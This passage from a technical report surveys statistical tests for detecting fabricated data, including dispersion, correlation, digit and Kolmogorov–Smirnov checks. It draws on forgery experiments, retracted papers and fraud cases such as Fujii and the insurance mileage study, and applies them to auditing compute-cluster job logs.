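Real submissions are usually burstier than a Poisson process. If users always submitted jobs in batches of five, and the batches arrived independently, D would be 5. Weekends also raise D. A cluster that averages 120 jobs on each of 20 weekdays and 50 on each of 8 weekend days still has a mean of 100, but its expected D is about 11. A log fabricated with Poisson arrivals therefore passes the test above but is still much too smooth for most clusters. The inspector has to get the usual value of D from a reference log.

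Automation, by contrast, lowers the variance relative to the mean. If a timer submits exactly 75 jobs every day, and users submit a Poisson-distributed number averaging 25, the daily counts have a mean of 100 and a variance of 25, the same as in the suspicious log. Before drawing any conclusion, the inspector should find the accounts that submit jobs on a schedule and repeat the test without them.

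### Missing relationships and repeated values

The tests so far look at one column at a time, but the columns of a genuine log are also related to one another. A chip that is working harder draws more power and gets hotter. A forger who invents each column separately may leave these relationships out. Data Colada, a blog that examines research data, gives an example from a psychology paper. Ratings of shame and embarrassment should rise and fall together, but in this paper's data their correlation was −0.27. (A correlation of 1 means that two quantities lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.)

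Crone (2025), in *Can statistical methods reliably detect fraudulent data?*, explains how to test a suspicious correlation. The analyst collects correlations between the same variables from similar genuine studies and checks whether the questioned one is out of line. For cluster logs, the inspector could collect them from reference logs. To compare a single pair of correlations, the usual method first converts each one:

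z = ½ · ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)).

With n independent pairs of readings, z has a standard deviation of about 1/√(n − 3). Suppose power and temperature have a correlation of 0.8 in the reference log and 0.3 in the questioned one, with one pair of readings from each of 103 jobs in each log. The values of z are 1.10 and 0.31, and their difference has a standard deviation of 0.14. The observed difference is more than five times that, which is too large to be chance. A correlation can also be too strong. If a script calculates temperature from power with a formula, the two columns will match more closely than real sensor readings do.

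A column can also be related to its own past. Autocorrelation measures this by comparing each value with the one k steps later:

rₖ = Σ (xₜ − x̄)(xₜ₊ₖ − x̄) / Σ (xₜ − x̄)².

For n independent values, the lag-k autocorrelation rₖ is close to zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. Telemetry taken every 15 seconds should be far from independent, because a hot chip will still be fairly hot at the next reading. A script that draws each temperature independently would produce an autocorrelation near zero, which is easy to detect.

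People who invent a sequence by hand may make it alternate too often. *Using statistics to detect potential data fabrication (WCRI 2015)* (2015) points out that people expect random sequences, such as coin tosses, to alternate more often than they do. Suppose a forger invents 400 running times that cross the median from one job to the next 60% of the time, instead of the 50% expected if jobs were independent. If the inspector codes times above the median as 1 and those below as 0, the autocorrelation at one step is 1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2, which is four standard deviations below the zero expected under independence. Users often submit similar jobs together, which would make the autocorrelation of genuine jobs positive and the forger's sequence stand out more.

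Copying data leaves exact repeats. *The value of statistical tools to detect data fabrication* (Hartgerink, Wicherts and van Assen, 2016) reproduces a table from a retracted paper by the psychologist Diederik Stapel in which 15 of the 32 cells are duplicates. In a cluster log, an operator who pastes a quiet week over a busy one leaves long runs of readings that occur twice. A program can search for these runs even if the operator has changed the dates.

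The larger the log, the longer a repeat must be to count as evidence of fabrication. Suppose chip power varies independently around a fixed average with a standard deviation of 2 watts, and the log records it to one decimal place. Two readings then match about 1.4% of the time. Acme's roughly five billion power readings make about 10¹⁹ pairs of starting points, so chance alone would produce about four matching runs of ten readings, but essentially none of 20. Real readings vary less than this, and an idle chip may report the same few values for hours, so the inspector should search only where the readings are changing.

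### Averages that cannot exist

Some invented summary statistics are arithmetically impossible. The GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means) uses the fact that an average of whole numbers can take only certain values. If an operator reports that 40 jobs used an average of 6.31 chips, the total would be 252.4 chips. The nearest possible totals, 252 and 253, give averages of 6.30 and 6.325, and neither rounds to 6.31. A related test, GRIMMER, does the same for standard deviations. With averages reported to two decimals, GRIM stops working above 100 values, because every average is then possible. A failure may also result from a typing error, and Crone found that neither test did better than chance at telling retracted psychology papers from legitimate ones. An inspector with the full job log doesn't need GRIM, because recomputing the average from the rows is easier.

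### Comparison with a reference log

Most of these tests need a theoretical distribution, which data from a cluster may not follow. *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools* (2019) therefore recommends comparing suspicious data with genuine data on the same topic. For a job log, this means comparing it with a genuine reference log.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a common way to compare two samples without assuming a shape for either. Let F(x) be the share of jobs in the questioned log that last x seconds or less, and G(x) the same share in the reference log. The test statistic is the largest gap between them:

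D = max |F(x) − G(x)|.

Here D is the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of job duration in the two logs, not the index of dispersion. If both sets of durations come from the same continuous distribution and the jobs are independent, D exceeds 1.36 × √((n + m)/(nm)) in about 5% of comparisons, where n and m are the numbers of jobs. For 1,000 jobs in each log, the limit is 0.061. If 50% of jobs in the reference log end within two minutes and only 35% in the questioned log do, D is at least 0.15 and the questioned log fails the test.

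With a million jobs in each log, the limit falls to 0.002, and two genuine logs would almost certainly fail. The inspector can avoid this by measuring how much genuine weeks differ within the reference log. If that log covers 26 weeks, the inspector calculates D between each week and the other 25, then between the questioned week and the reference log. A genuine week from the same source would have the largest D of all 27 only about 4% of the time. The same ranking works for the index of dispersion, the autocorrelation or any other statistic in this section. However, a genuine week can also rank first if it comes from a different cluster, or from the same cluster after a change in its workload.

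A very small D is suspicious too. Two independent samples of 1,000 jobs typically have a D of about 0.04, and a D of 0.015 or less occurs only about once in 2,000 comparisons. An operator who copied a public log and changed a few rows could produce a D that small. If an inspector used the same public log as the reference, the operator's log would match it more closely than the public log's own weeks match one another.

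## Experiments in which people were asked to fabricate data

To choose among these tests, an inspector needs to know how often each one catches a forgery. Researchers can measure this by paying people to fabricate data and checking which tests distinguish the fabricated data from genuine data. Chris Hartgerink of Tilburg University and three colleagues ran two such experiments, in which psychologists fabricated the data. *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools* first described the experiments, and *Contributions towards understanding and building sustainable science* (Hartgerink, 2020) gives the final figures.

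### Summary results from four studies

The first experiment used anchoring, in which people shift their estimates toward a number they have just seen. In the classic study, people were asked whether African countries make up more or less than a given percentage of the UN, and then guessed the actual percentage. Those given 10% guessed 25% on average, and those given 65% guessed 45%.

The researchers emailed 1,000 psychologists, and 39 of them supplied fabricated results for four anchoring studies. The studies were about the distance from San Francisco to New York, the population of Chicago, the height of Mount Everest and the number of babies born each day in the US. For each study, a forger invented a mean and a standard deviation for men and for women under both a low and a high anchor, for a total of 32 numbers across the four studies. The numbers had to show an anchoring effect that was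 the same for both sexes, and no overall difference between men and women. A spreadsheet calculated the significance tests as the forgers typed and showed a check mark when a result met the requirements. Each forger could claim a $30 gift card, and the three whose data were hardest to detect could win another $50.

The researchers took genuine data from 36 laboratories that had run the same four studies for Many Labs, a large project that repeated well-known experiments. The table shows how well each test separated genuine from fabricated data, and how many datasets it flagged at a p-value cut-off of 1%.

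| Test | AUROC | Fabricated sets flagged (of 39) | Genuine sets flagged (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| p-values for sex differences | 0.50 | 12 | 6 |
| p-values for differences in anchoring between sexes | 0.52 | 11 | 8 |
| Standard deviations too similar, all groups pooled | 0.26 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, measured by range | 0.54 | 39 | 36 |
| Standard deviations too similar, unlike groups separated | 0.76 | 9 | 0 |
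| The same, measured by range | 0.83 | 9 | 0 |
| Size of the anchoring effect | 0.73 to 0.76 | – | – |

The p-value tests are meant to detect groups that are too alike. Someone who invents two groups with no real difference may make them nearly identical, which gives p-values close to 1. The psychologists didn't do this, and the tests did no better than chance. They also flagged 17% and 22% of the genuine sets instead of the intended 1%. The calculation treats the four p-values in a set as independent, and Hartgerink warns that they may not be.

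The forgers could see these p-values in the spreadsheet, which may be why they got them right. Hartgerink notes that the method has worked in real fraud cases, where the suspicious pattern appeared only when investigators compared results across experiments. An operator can likewise check any statistic it thinks of before handing over a log. An inspector may therefore learn more from quantities the forger is unlikely to have calculated, such as how much the spread of running times varies from user to user.

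The results for standard deviations depended on how the researchers grouped the data. Their planned analysis treated all 16 standard deviations in a dataset as estimates of the same quantity, although some were measured in miles and others in numbers of babies. One version of this analysis flagged none of the 75 datasets, and the other flagged all of them. When the researchers compared only groups from the same study with the same anchor, the test flagged nine fabricated datasets and no genuine ones.

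Pooling busy and idle chips can hide a forgery in the same way. Suppose a forger reports standard deviations of almost exactly 8 watts for five busy chips and 1 watt for five idle ones. The ten standardized variances have a standard deviation of about 1.0, whereas chance would produce 0.28 if all ten chips had the same true variance, so the test misses the forgery.

The researchers thought of separating the groups only after the planned analysis had failed, so the improvement needs to be confirmed on new data. Hartgerink's confidence intervals also look too narrow. He gives 0.73 to 0.79 for the AUROC of 0.76, but a standard approximation for 39 fabricated and 36 genuine sets gives roughly 0.65 to 0.87. The difference between 0.76 and 0.83 could easily be due to chance. There were no false alarms among the 36 genuine sets, but that result is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about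 8%.

The size of the anchoring effect was about as good a guide and much simpler to use. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median effect was 0.89 in the fabricated data and 0.66 in the genuine data. In each of the four studies, between 54% and 67% of the fabricated effects were larger than every genuine one. A cut-off just above the largest genuine effect would have caught more than half of the fabricated effects with no false alarms, but nobody could have known in advance where to set it.

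The forgers had to produce an anchoring effect, and most of them made it too large. An operator who wants to show that a cluster mainly served customers might similarly report too large a share of customer work. But the anchoring effect is about the same size in every laboratory that measures it, while the mix of work varies between clusters. An inspector could therefore judge the share excessive only by comparing it with earlier months on the same cluster or with other evidence of what the cluster was for.

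Combining the tests didn't help. The best combination of p-values and standard deviations had an AUROC of 0.68 and flagged 15 of the 36 genuine sets as fabricated. A forgery can be unrealistic in one respect and realistic in others, so adding weak tests can obscure the evidence from a good one.

### Reaction times

The fabricated data in the second experiment are more like a job log because the forgers had to invent durations. The experiment used the Stroop task, in which people name the color a word is printed in. They answer more slowly when the word names a different color, such as "red" printed in blue.

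The researchers first invited 80 Dutch and Flemish psychologists who had published on the task, but only two took part. They then wrote to psychology staff throughout the Dutch universities and ended up with 28 participants. Each participant invented 100 numbers, giving 25 fictitious people a mean reaction time and a standard deviation for matching words and the same for mismatched words. They had as long as they liked until an interview in which they explained their methods. Each received €100, and the best three earned €100 more. The genuine data came from 21 sites in a later Many Labs project.

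| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| First digits of the means, against Benford's law | 0.02 and 0.04 |
| First digits of the standard deviations, against Benford's law | 0.16 and 0.55 |
| Last digits, against a uniform distribution | 0.38 to 0.51 |
| Correlations between columns | 0.71 to 0.83 for three of the four pairs |
| Size of the Stroop effect | 0.98 |
| Range of the standard deviations | 1.00 |
| Last digits, correlations and standard deviations combined | 0.96 |

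Testing the mean reaction times against Benford's law made the genuine dataset look more suspicious than the fabricated one in 96% of pairs (an AUROC of 0.04). Genuine reaction times don't follow the law, because hardly anyone reacts in less than 50 milliseconds or takes more than 2,000, and the test rejected all 49 datasets. The fabricated means were more spread out and came closer to following it. Comparing the first digits with those of genuine data, instead of Benford's frequencies, might have separated the two groups well, because the digits reflected how long the reaction times were, but it would have been simpler to compare the reaction times themselves.

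The last-digit test flagged at most two fabricated sets and two genuine ones at the 5% level. This is weaker evidence against the test than it seems, because each test used only 25 numbers, half the minimum Hartgerink recommends. Suppose a forger never ended a number in 0 or 5 and used the other eight digits equally often. The test would miss this forgery about 70% of the time with 25 numbers, but would almost certainly catch it with the 640 or so pretraining jobs in the Kalos log.

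The 28 forgers had no strong digit habit in common. Together they invented 700 means for each type of word, and the pooled last digits were close to uniform. Individual habits could still have cancelled out, and most of the forgers used a random-number generator.

Standard deviations separated the genuine datasets from the fabricated ones perfectly. In the genuine data, some people's reaction times varied much more than other people's, while the forgers gave everyone too similar an amount of variation. But the p-value was 0.006 or less for every dataset, including the genuine ones, so an inspector using the usual 5% cut-off would have called all 49 fabricated. The combined test had the same problem. The theoretical model fitted neither kind of data, so only the comparison between them was informative. Hartgerink also cautions that the perfect separation is probably particular to this sample.

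The correlation tests relied on relationships that the forgers may not have known about, such as the tendency of people who are slower on average to have more variable reaction times. The correlation between a person's mean and standard deviation gave an AUROC of 0.82 for matching words and 0.83 for mismatched ones. The correlation between the means for the two kinds of word gave 0.71. For the correlation between the two standard deviations, Hartgerink gives 0.55 in one place and figures that imply 0.84 in another, apparently from two versions of the test. All these values may be slightly too high, because the researchers calculated the normal range of correlations from the same 21 genuine sets they tested.

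The fabricated correlations were not simply too strong. At most 14% of them were higher than every genuine one, and many were too low.

A job log contains similar relationships. Users whose jobs run longer on average may also have more variable running times, and a reference log would show how strong that tendency is. Relationships are harder to forge than digits partly because there are so many of them. A forger can correct the digits one column at a time, but ten columns form 45 pairs, and changing one column to fix its relationship with a second can disrupt its relationship with a third.

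### What random-number generators changed

Eleven of the 39 forgers in the first experiment said they had used a random-number generator. Their anchoring effects were less exaggerated and harder to detect, with an average AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.80 for the others. The AUROC of the best test of standard deviations fell less, from 0.85 to 0.78.

In the second experiment, 19 of the 28 forgers used a generator, which made no consistent difference to detection. The test of standard deviations detected the fabricated data perfectly with or without one. When forgers used a generator, the correlation between the two means detected fabrication less well (0.66 instead of 0.83), but one of the correlations between means and standard deviations detected it better (0.85 instead of 0.75). These differences are tentative because the groups are small and the forgers chose their own methods.

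Copying genuine data preserves structure that randomly generated data lacks. A few forgers in the second experiment said they had started from the public Many Labs data or other open data. The tests still did well overall, but Hartgerink did not analyze those forgers' datasets separately. *Detecting fabrication in large-scale molecular omics data*, a study of tumor genetics, reports that fakes from a random-number generator differed clearly from real samples, while fakes that reused real values lay close to them.

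### Correlations and first digits invented by hand

Hartgerink also cites a 2003 experiment in which 34 staff members at two Iranian medical schools each invented the heights and weights of 40 female students. They worked without a computer, guided by summary figures from a real group. The real correlation between height and weight was 0.43, and about 95% of genuine samples of that size would have a correlation between 0.14 and 0.65. The correlation was above 0.70 in 18 of the 34 invented sets and at least 0.90 in ten.

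The same people then each invented birth weights and lengths of pregnancy for 40 babies. In the real records, which covered only babies born at 38 weeks or later, the two were almost uncorrelated. Although the staff knew this, 22 of their 34 invented sets had a correlation significantly different from zero, nearly always a positive one. Only 4.4% of random samples of 40 real babies had a significant correlation.

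In a third task, seventeen nursing staff at a Canadian university invented test scores for two groups of students, and many made the difference between the groups smaller than it really was. Hartgerink cites the experiment as evidence that forgers exaggerate effects, which fits the first two tasks but not this one. The nursing staff were trying to imitate a table of results, while the anchoring forgers had to produce a significant effect. The direction of the error may depend on what the forger wants to prove, so an inspector shouldn't assume that forged figures will always be too large.

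The laboratory evidence on first digits is harder to interpret. *Tools of the data detective* (Crone and Green, 2025) reports that Benford's law did not help detect invented numbers when people wrote down arbitrary ones. It did help in Diekmann's 2007 experiment, where people invented regression coefficients, which measure how strongly one quantity depends on another. Crone and Green think the second task is more realistic because a forger invents numbers that are supposed to mean something.

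Hartgerink cites the same experiment to make nearly the opposite point, that people may be able to invent numbers that fit Benford's law. Both interpretations can be right if, as Diekmann suggested, the second digit reveals more than the first. Either way, the experiment doesn't justify relying on first digits alone. Running times are also meaningful quantities, and in the reaction-time experiment the fabricated data fit Benford's law more closely than the genuine data did.

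### A comparison with retracted papers

Volunteers who fabricate data for a gift card may not behave like people who do it to advance a career. Crone therefore tested some of the same methods on 70 psychology papers that journals had retracted for fabricated or falsified data. He compared these papers with 366 others from the same journals and years, on similar subjects.

Effect sizes again worked best. Crone measured them with Cohen's d, the difference between two group means divided by their standard deviation. The median was 0.95 in the retracted papers and 0.57 in the others. Of the 36 retracted papers with enough data to compare individually with their own controls, 19 had significantly larger effects. He did not run the same comparison on legitimate papers, so the false-positive rate is unknown.

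The p-value test flagged none of the retracted papers and 3% of the controls. GRIM and GRIMMER did no better than chance because impossible values were rare in both groups. About 98.0% of the averages in retracted papers passed GRIM, compared with 98.5% in the controls. Crone often had to estimate each group's size from the study design, which may have hidden some errors.

A program that recalculates p-values also found minor mistakes in a smaller share of the results in the retracted papers (5.9%) than in the control papers (9.3%). Crone suggests that fabricators may take extra care to avoid suspicion. If operators do the same, a forged log could contain fewer arithmetic errors than a genuine one.

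Crone's results agree with Hartgerink's on both effect sizes and p-values, which is useful because Crone considers Hartgerink's experiments contrived. Crone's sample has a different weakness in that it includes only frauds that somebody noticed, and unusually large effects may be one reason they noticed. The controls could include forgers who kept their effects modest.

### Psychologists and cluster operators

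The forgers in all these experiments worked alone, for small rewards, and produced at most 100 numbers for any one task. Hartgerink's forgers knew that the researchers would use statistical tests but not which ones. A cluster operator could assign a team of engineers to forge logs for months. The engineers would have the cluster's genuine logs and could run every published test on a draft, correcting it until it passed.

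The forgers in these experiments also did not have to invent a sequence of events, so the results do not show how well people imitate the daily rhythm of job submissions or the way each sensor reading depends on the last. Even the "raw" data in the Stroop experiment were averages for each person, not individual reaction times. The equivalent in a cluster log would be one line of averages per job, without telemetry.

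A log's size helps the inspector, because chance variation matters less with thousands of jobs than with 25 people. But genuine logs differ more from one another than the genuine datasets in these experiments did. The laboratories in each Many Labs project followed the same instructions, and the researchers could compare 36 laboratories in the first experiment and 21 in the second. Clusters have different chips, schedulers and users, and an inspector may have only one reference log, from a cluster that did different work.

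## Fabrication cases in research and official figures

Unlike researchers running an experiment, investigators in a real case don't know beforehand which data are fake. They have to decide from the numbers and any other evidence, which may include notebooks, witnesses and original records. Universities and journals have sometimes accepted that statistical tests exposed a fabrication, but official reviewers have also found similar evidence insufficient.

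### Colony counts from one laboratory

Pitt and Hill could make an unusually good comparison because they had copies of the notebooks of ten people in one radiation-biology laboratory who had followed nearly the same protocol. Each person exposed hamster cells to a radioactive substance, counted the cells with a machine and spread samples on three dishes. About a week later, they hand-counted the colonies that had grown from surviving cells. Later analysis used the average of the three colony counts.

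Helene Hill, a member of the laboratory, had doubts about one of the ten. In his notebooks, one of the three colony counts was often the average of all three. One entry is 93, 100 and 86, which average 93. Someone who wanted a particular average could quickly produce such a triple by writing the average first, then adding an amount to it for one dish and subtracting about the same amount for another.

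To find out how often this happens by chance, Pitt and Hill modeled the three counts as independent Poisson variables with the same mean. The probability that one of them equals the rounded average depends on the size of the counts. It is about 26% when the dishes average 20 colonies and under 14% when they average 100. Pitt and Hill looked up this probability, pᵢ, for every triple. The number of triples that contain their own average then has

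expected value Σ pᵢ and standard deviation √(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)).

For the worker's 1,343 colony triples, the expected count is 220.3, with a standard deviation of 13.4. The actual count was 690, which is 35 standard deviations too high. The excess doesn't depend on estimating each pᵢ well, because the probability under the model never exceeds 42%, and even if every triple had that probability, the expected count would be only about 564.

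| Check | The worker | Nine colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Colony triples containing their average | 690 of 1,343 (expected 220) | 109 of 572 (expected 108) |
| Cell-count triples containing their average | 173 of 1,716 (expected 98) | 36 of 929 (expected 40) |
| Last digits of cell counts, χ² (5% limit 16.92) | 456.4 | 16.0 |
| Last digits of colony counts, χ² | 200.7 | 1.65 |
| Cell counts with equal last two digits | 12.3% | 9.9% |

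Pitt and Hill noticed the pattern in the colony counts before testing it on the same counts, so any p-value overstates the evidence. That can't explain a gap of 35 standard deviations, though, and the cell counts provided a partly separate check. The worker had less reason to manipulate those, since their averages mattered less, but the excess appeared there too.

The last digits are hard to explain innocently. Counting colonies by hand leaves some room for judgment, but the worker copied the cell counts from the machine's display. Pitt and Hill found no evidence that an operator can influence the last digit it shows. Of his 5,155 cell counts, 730 ended in 2 and only 335 in 4. His colleagues had supplied fewer counts, and small samples pass the test more easily, so Pitt and Hill also tested random samples of 314 of his digits, the size of the smallest set of cell counts from an outside laboratory.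 These samples failed as well.

The genuine data also had oddities. The last digits of the colleagues' colony counts were so close to uniform that chance would produce a closer fit only 0.4% of the time, which is suspicious by the tests for excessive regularity. Three outside laboratories supplied 266 triples, of which only four contained their average, although the model predicted 16. Chance would produce such a shortfall less than once in a thousand times, so the model probably understates how much real dishes differ. If so, the error favors the worker, because a more accurate model would predict that even fewer than 220 of his triples would contain their average.

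Pitt and Hill also pooled the nine colleagues' data, so one person's habits could have cancelled out another's. The comparison shows that the worker differed from the group, but it doesn't give a false-positive rate for individuals.

In 2014 Hill and Pitt added evidence that didn't depend on digit patterns. Two colleagues had tried to repeat the experiments behind two published papers. Under the conditions used, the radioactive substance should quickly kill only the cells that are copying their DNA, about 40% of them. Survival should therefore drop at first and then fall much more slowly, as it did in the colleagues' experiments and in nearly all earlier studies that used similar conditions. In the published experiments it kept falling steeply, until the colleagues had more than 100 times as many survivors at the same dose. Hill and Pitt caution that a failure to replicate does not necessarily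 imply misconduct, but this discrepancy would remain even if the published digits had looked genuine.

Official reviewers had already rejected similar allegations. In *United States ex rel. Hill v. University of Medicine & Dentistry*, Judge Scirica (2011) describes how Hill accused a colleague, apparently the same man, of fabricating data for a grant application. In 2001, the university's research-integrity committee found too little evidence to go further. The Office of Research Integrity (ORI), which oversees misconduct inquiries in publicly funded US health research, analyzed the data itself and reached the same conclusion. Hill brought the university statistical evidence in 2002, but the committee decided that statistics alone did not justify an investigation.

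She then sued under a law against defrauding the government. The trial court ruled against her in 2010, and the appeals court upheld the ruling in 2011, agreeing that she had shown neither that the data were false nor that the defendants knew they were. These proceedings ended before the 2013 paper appeared, so the reviewers may not have seen the full comparison with the nine colleagues.

The 2013 paper concludes that the worker's data are not genuine. Pitt and Hill's later journal version, *Statistical analysis of numerical preclinical radiobiological data* (2016), uses the same counts but concludes only that he did not obtain his data the same way as the others. The milder conclusion is easier to defend. The tests make it very unlikely that his counts came from the stated procedure by chance, but fabrication is Pitt and Hill's inference, which none of the three official reviews supported.

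### The Imanishi-Kari decision

ORI has failed to prove a case with statistics. In 1994 it accused the immunologist Thereza Imanishi-Kari of fabricating data connected with a 1986 paper on the immune systems of mice, and proposed barring her from federal grants for ten years. James Mosimann, who had helped develop the terminal-digit tests, analyzed some of her data for ORI and testified that they were fabricated. After a six-week hearing, the HHS Departmental Appeals Board ruled in *Thereza Imanishi-Kari, Ph.D., DAB No. 1582* (1996) that ORI had not proved any of its charges.

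The board accepted that ORI's arithmetic was mostly correct but objected to its assumptions. ORI expected certain results to be random. According to Mosimann's own published work, this depended on experimental conditions, which were unlikely to apply according to unrebutted testimony. ORI had also used unquestioned data as controls, but the board found that they were not comparable with the questioned data. The defense's expert showed that other reasonable analyses could lead to different conclusions. Even ORI's second statistician said he would not conclude from the statistics alone that anyone had fabricated the data.

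The board also considered what a forger would have gained. None of the data that ORI analyzed statistically appeared in the published paper, and many of the questioned notebook pages contained contradictory or bizarre results that would only have attracted attention. One of ORI's own witnesses testified that people who fake experiments usually produce data that are too accurate.

The board also didn't hold it against Imanishi-Kari that she couldn't explain every anomaly. Nobody had raised the statistical patterns until 1990, more than five years after the experiments, and an innocent person might no longer know what had caused them. A cluster operator could be in the same position if an inspector found an odd pattern in a log from several years earlier.

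Pitt and Hill's controls would answer part of the board's objection, because the colleagues used the same machine and nearly the same protocol. The equivalent for a job log would be records from other users of the same cluster over the same months. But if the operator is the suspected forger, it may have altered those records too.

### Car mileages from a random-number generator

The best-documented case of machine-made data is in the work of five researchers who reported in 2012 that people answer a form more honestly if they sign it at the top instead of the bottom. One of their studies used data on 13,488 customers of a US car insurer, who reported the odometer readings of up to four cars each. Customers who signed at the top appeared to have driven about 2,400 more miles since their previous reading than those who signed at the bottom.

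In 2020 the same five researchers and two others reported that they could not reproduce the results of the paper's other studies. They also noticed that the two groups of insurance customers had differed by about 15,000 miles in their readings from before the experiment. With groups of that size and so much variation between cars, random assignment would typically produce a difference of less than 1,000 miles. The researchers suspected that the assignment had failed and posted the data. Anonymous researchers downloaded the file, and in August 2021 Data Colada published an analysis written with them.

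The miles driven between the two readings were spread evenly from 0 to 50,000. For the first car on each policy, 115 customers had driven 500 miles or less and 126 had driven between 49,500 and 50,000, but nobody had driven more than 50,000. Real mileages cluster around a moderate distance, with a few people driving very far, as in the British government figures that Data Colada used for comparison. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test against a uniform distribution from 0 to 50,000 gave a p-value of 0.84. This high p-value counted against the data, because they closely fitted a distribution that genuine mileages would not be expected to follow.

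A first-digit test would also have flagged these mileages, since uniform data don't follow Benford's law, but it would probably have flagged genuine mileages too.

The second clue was that the later odometer readings showed no sign of rounding. People often round an odometer reading when they write it down, and many of the earlier readings were multiples of 100 or 1,000. In the later readings, such numbers were no more common than any others. Their last digits were uniform, which would pass the terminal-digit test but here was a sign of fabrication. In Pitt and Hill's case, a machine had produced the cell counts, so uneven digits suggested that a person had changed them. An inspector therefore has to know how each number got into the log. A running time comes from the system clock, so all last digits should be equally likely unless a time limit ended the job. A user types the time limit and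 will usually choose a round number. If a forger's script picked both at random, the running times might pass the digit test while the limits included too few round numbers.

The third clue was copying. The earlier readings for the first car were split evenly between two fonts, with 6,744 in Calibri and 6,744 in Cambria. Round numbers were common only among the Calibri readings. Each Calibri customer also seemed to have a Cambria counterpart with similar readings. For example, each of the 22 Calibri customers with four cars matched a Cambria customer whose four readings were all higher, by less than 1,000 miles each. Data Colada concluded that somebody had copied half of the file and added a random number between 0 and 1,000 to each reading, perhaps to hide the copying.

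A search for exact duplicates would have missed these pairs. Comparing one car at a time wouldn't have worked either, because in a file of this size most readings have another within 1,000 miles by chance. A match on four cars at once is much rarer. When Data Colada sorted the four-car policies by the mileage of the fourth car, 20 of the 22 pairs were in adjacent rows. As a formal check, they simulated a million ways of dividing the genuine-looking variation between the two fonts, using a method that made the halves as similar as possible, and none produced halves as similar as the real ones. An inspector could look for copied jobs in the same way, by comparing chip count, running time, average power and energy together and allowing a small difference in each.

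*Fabrication in a study about honesty* (2024) repeats the main checks on the same file and also finds that the mileages were very likely fabricated. It adds that all four cars on a policy had the same average mileage, about 25,000, although a household normally drives its main car further than its others. It also suggests that the forger could have created the difference between the groups by adding 2,500 miles to about half of the records in one group and subtracting 2,500 from about half in the other, while keeping every value between 0 and 50,000. These changes closely reproduce the published result. This reconstruction is only a possibility, and the evidence for fabrication doesn't depend on it.

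The journal retracted the paper, and its notice cited Data Colada's analysis. Data Colada acknowledges that the spreadsheet alone can't show who fabricated the data. It could have been someone on the research side or at the insurance company. The same problem would arise if several parties handled a log, such as a cluster operator, a cloud customer and a contractor who prepares the report.

This is the closest known case to a log filled in by a simple script. Suppose an operator generated running times uniformly between zero and 24 hours. Only about 0.14% of the jobs would last two minutes or less, compared with half of the GPU jobs in the Acme logs, and there would be no excess of jobs at one hour or any other common time limit. An inspector would see both problems in a histogram and would hardly need a formal test. The fonts were available as evidence only because the data were in a spreadsheet.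 A plain-text log has no fonts, so the inspector would have to find copied rows from the numbers.

### Averages in published papers

Some investigators have had only published tables to work with. In 2000, three anesthesiologists wrote a letter calling the results of a Japanese colleague, Yoshitaka Fujii, "incredibly nice". In 2012, John Carlisle, a British anesthetist, examined 168 of Fujii's clinical trials, using trials by other researchers as a comparison. When patients are assigned to treatments at random, the groups' average age, height or weight beforehand should differ only by chance, and the differences should have a predictable spread across many trials. For most of the variables Carlisle tested, the differences in Fujii's trials did not have that spread. The Japanese Society of Anesthesiologists investigated separately and concluded the same year that 172 of Fujii's papers contained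 fabricated data.

Carlisle's method depends on random assignment, which lets the investigator work out what genuine data should look like without a reference dataset. Cluster logs rarely have a similar source of randomness, because users choose when to submit jobs and schedulers assign them to machines by rule. An inspector could introduce some by choosing chips at random for a standard benchmark, then check whether the results vary as much as they should.

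Simonsohn became suspicious of the psychologists Dirk Smeesters and Lawrence Sanna because the experimental groups in their studies had very different averages but nearly identical standard deviations. He ran his simulation test, then checked comparable studies by other researchers and found that their standard deviations varied more. He also obtained raw data from Smeesters, including the prices people said they would pay for a T-shirt. Most of these prices were not multiples of five dollars, although genuine answers to such questions often are. Both men resigned from their universities, and journals retracted some of their papers. Smeesters admitted leaving out participants to strengthen his results but denied inventing data.

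According to a post listed in Data Colada's *Fake data*, Smeesters, Sanna and Diederik Stapel each faked data differently, but all of their data lacked the noise found in genuine measurements. The same page describes a psychology paper whose results were too close to a straight line. Its author defended the paper, but an investigating committee found misconduct. So statistical evidence has persuaded some committees, even though it failed in the Hill and Imanishi-Kari cases.

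### Deficits and elections

Members of the European Union are supposed to keep their budget deficits below 3% of GDP, which gives governments a reason to adjust the figures they report. *Fact and Fiction in EU-Governmental Economic Data* (Rauch et al., 2011) tested the first digits of deficit-related figures that member states had submitted to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Among the countries using the euro, Greece's figures departed furthest from Benford's law.

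By then, the Greek figures were known to be unreliable. In October 2009 Greece had raised its estimate of that year's deficit from 3.7% to 12.5% of GDP, and in January 2010 the European Commission had published a report on the misreporting. The digit test therefore agreed with what officials had already found by checking the accounts. This is only weak evidence for the test, because with 16 countries in the euro area at the time, Greece had about a 6% chance of ranking first even if the digits were unrelated to misreporting.

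The test would also miss some ways of making a deficit look smaller. If a government leaves out a hospital's unpaid bills or records a loan as income, the figures it reports can all be genuine. A digit test would miss relabelled jobs in a log for the same reason.

Researchers often can't establish whether fraud took place in an election. In *Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud*, Deckert, Myagkov and Ordeshook (2011) tried to get around this by simulating fair and fraudulent elections, and by collecting results from real elections that other investigations had found either fraudulent or probably clean. Agreement with Benford's law had no consistent relation to fraud in either set, and they compared its success rate to that of a coin toss.

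Walter Mebane, a political scientist who had developed digit tests for elections, disagreed in a comment published the same year. The disputed test compares the average second digit of vote counts with 4.187, the average expected under Benford's law. Mebane objected that the simulations didn't resemble any actual election and that Deckert and colleagues had applied the test to vote totals from areas of the wrong size. He also argued that the expected digits should be based on the features of ordinary elections, such as people voting tactically for their second choice. He wrote that it was an open question whether the tests could then detect fraud.

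Neither side therefore defended a simple comparison with Benford's frequencies. Vote counts from districts of similar size often cover too narrow a range to follow Benford's law anyway. Mebane's remedy requires data from elections known to be honest, and such data, like reference logs, may be hard to find.

### Values just below a threshold

Forgers sometimes only need to get a number below a limit. Chinese cities used to report a daily air-pollution index, and the government counted any day with an index of 100 or less as a "blue-sky day". Officials had an incentive to report as many of these days as possible. *'Effortless Perfection'* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2014) looked for a sudden drop in the number of days just above the cut-off.

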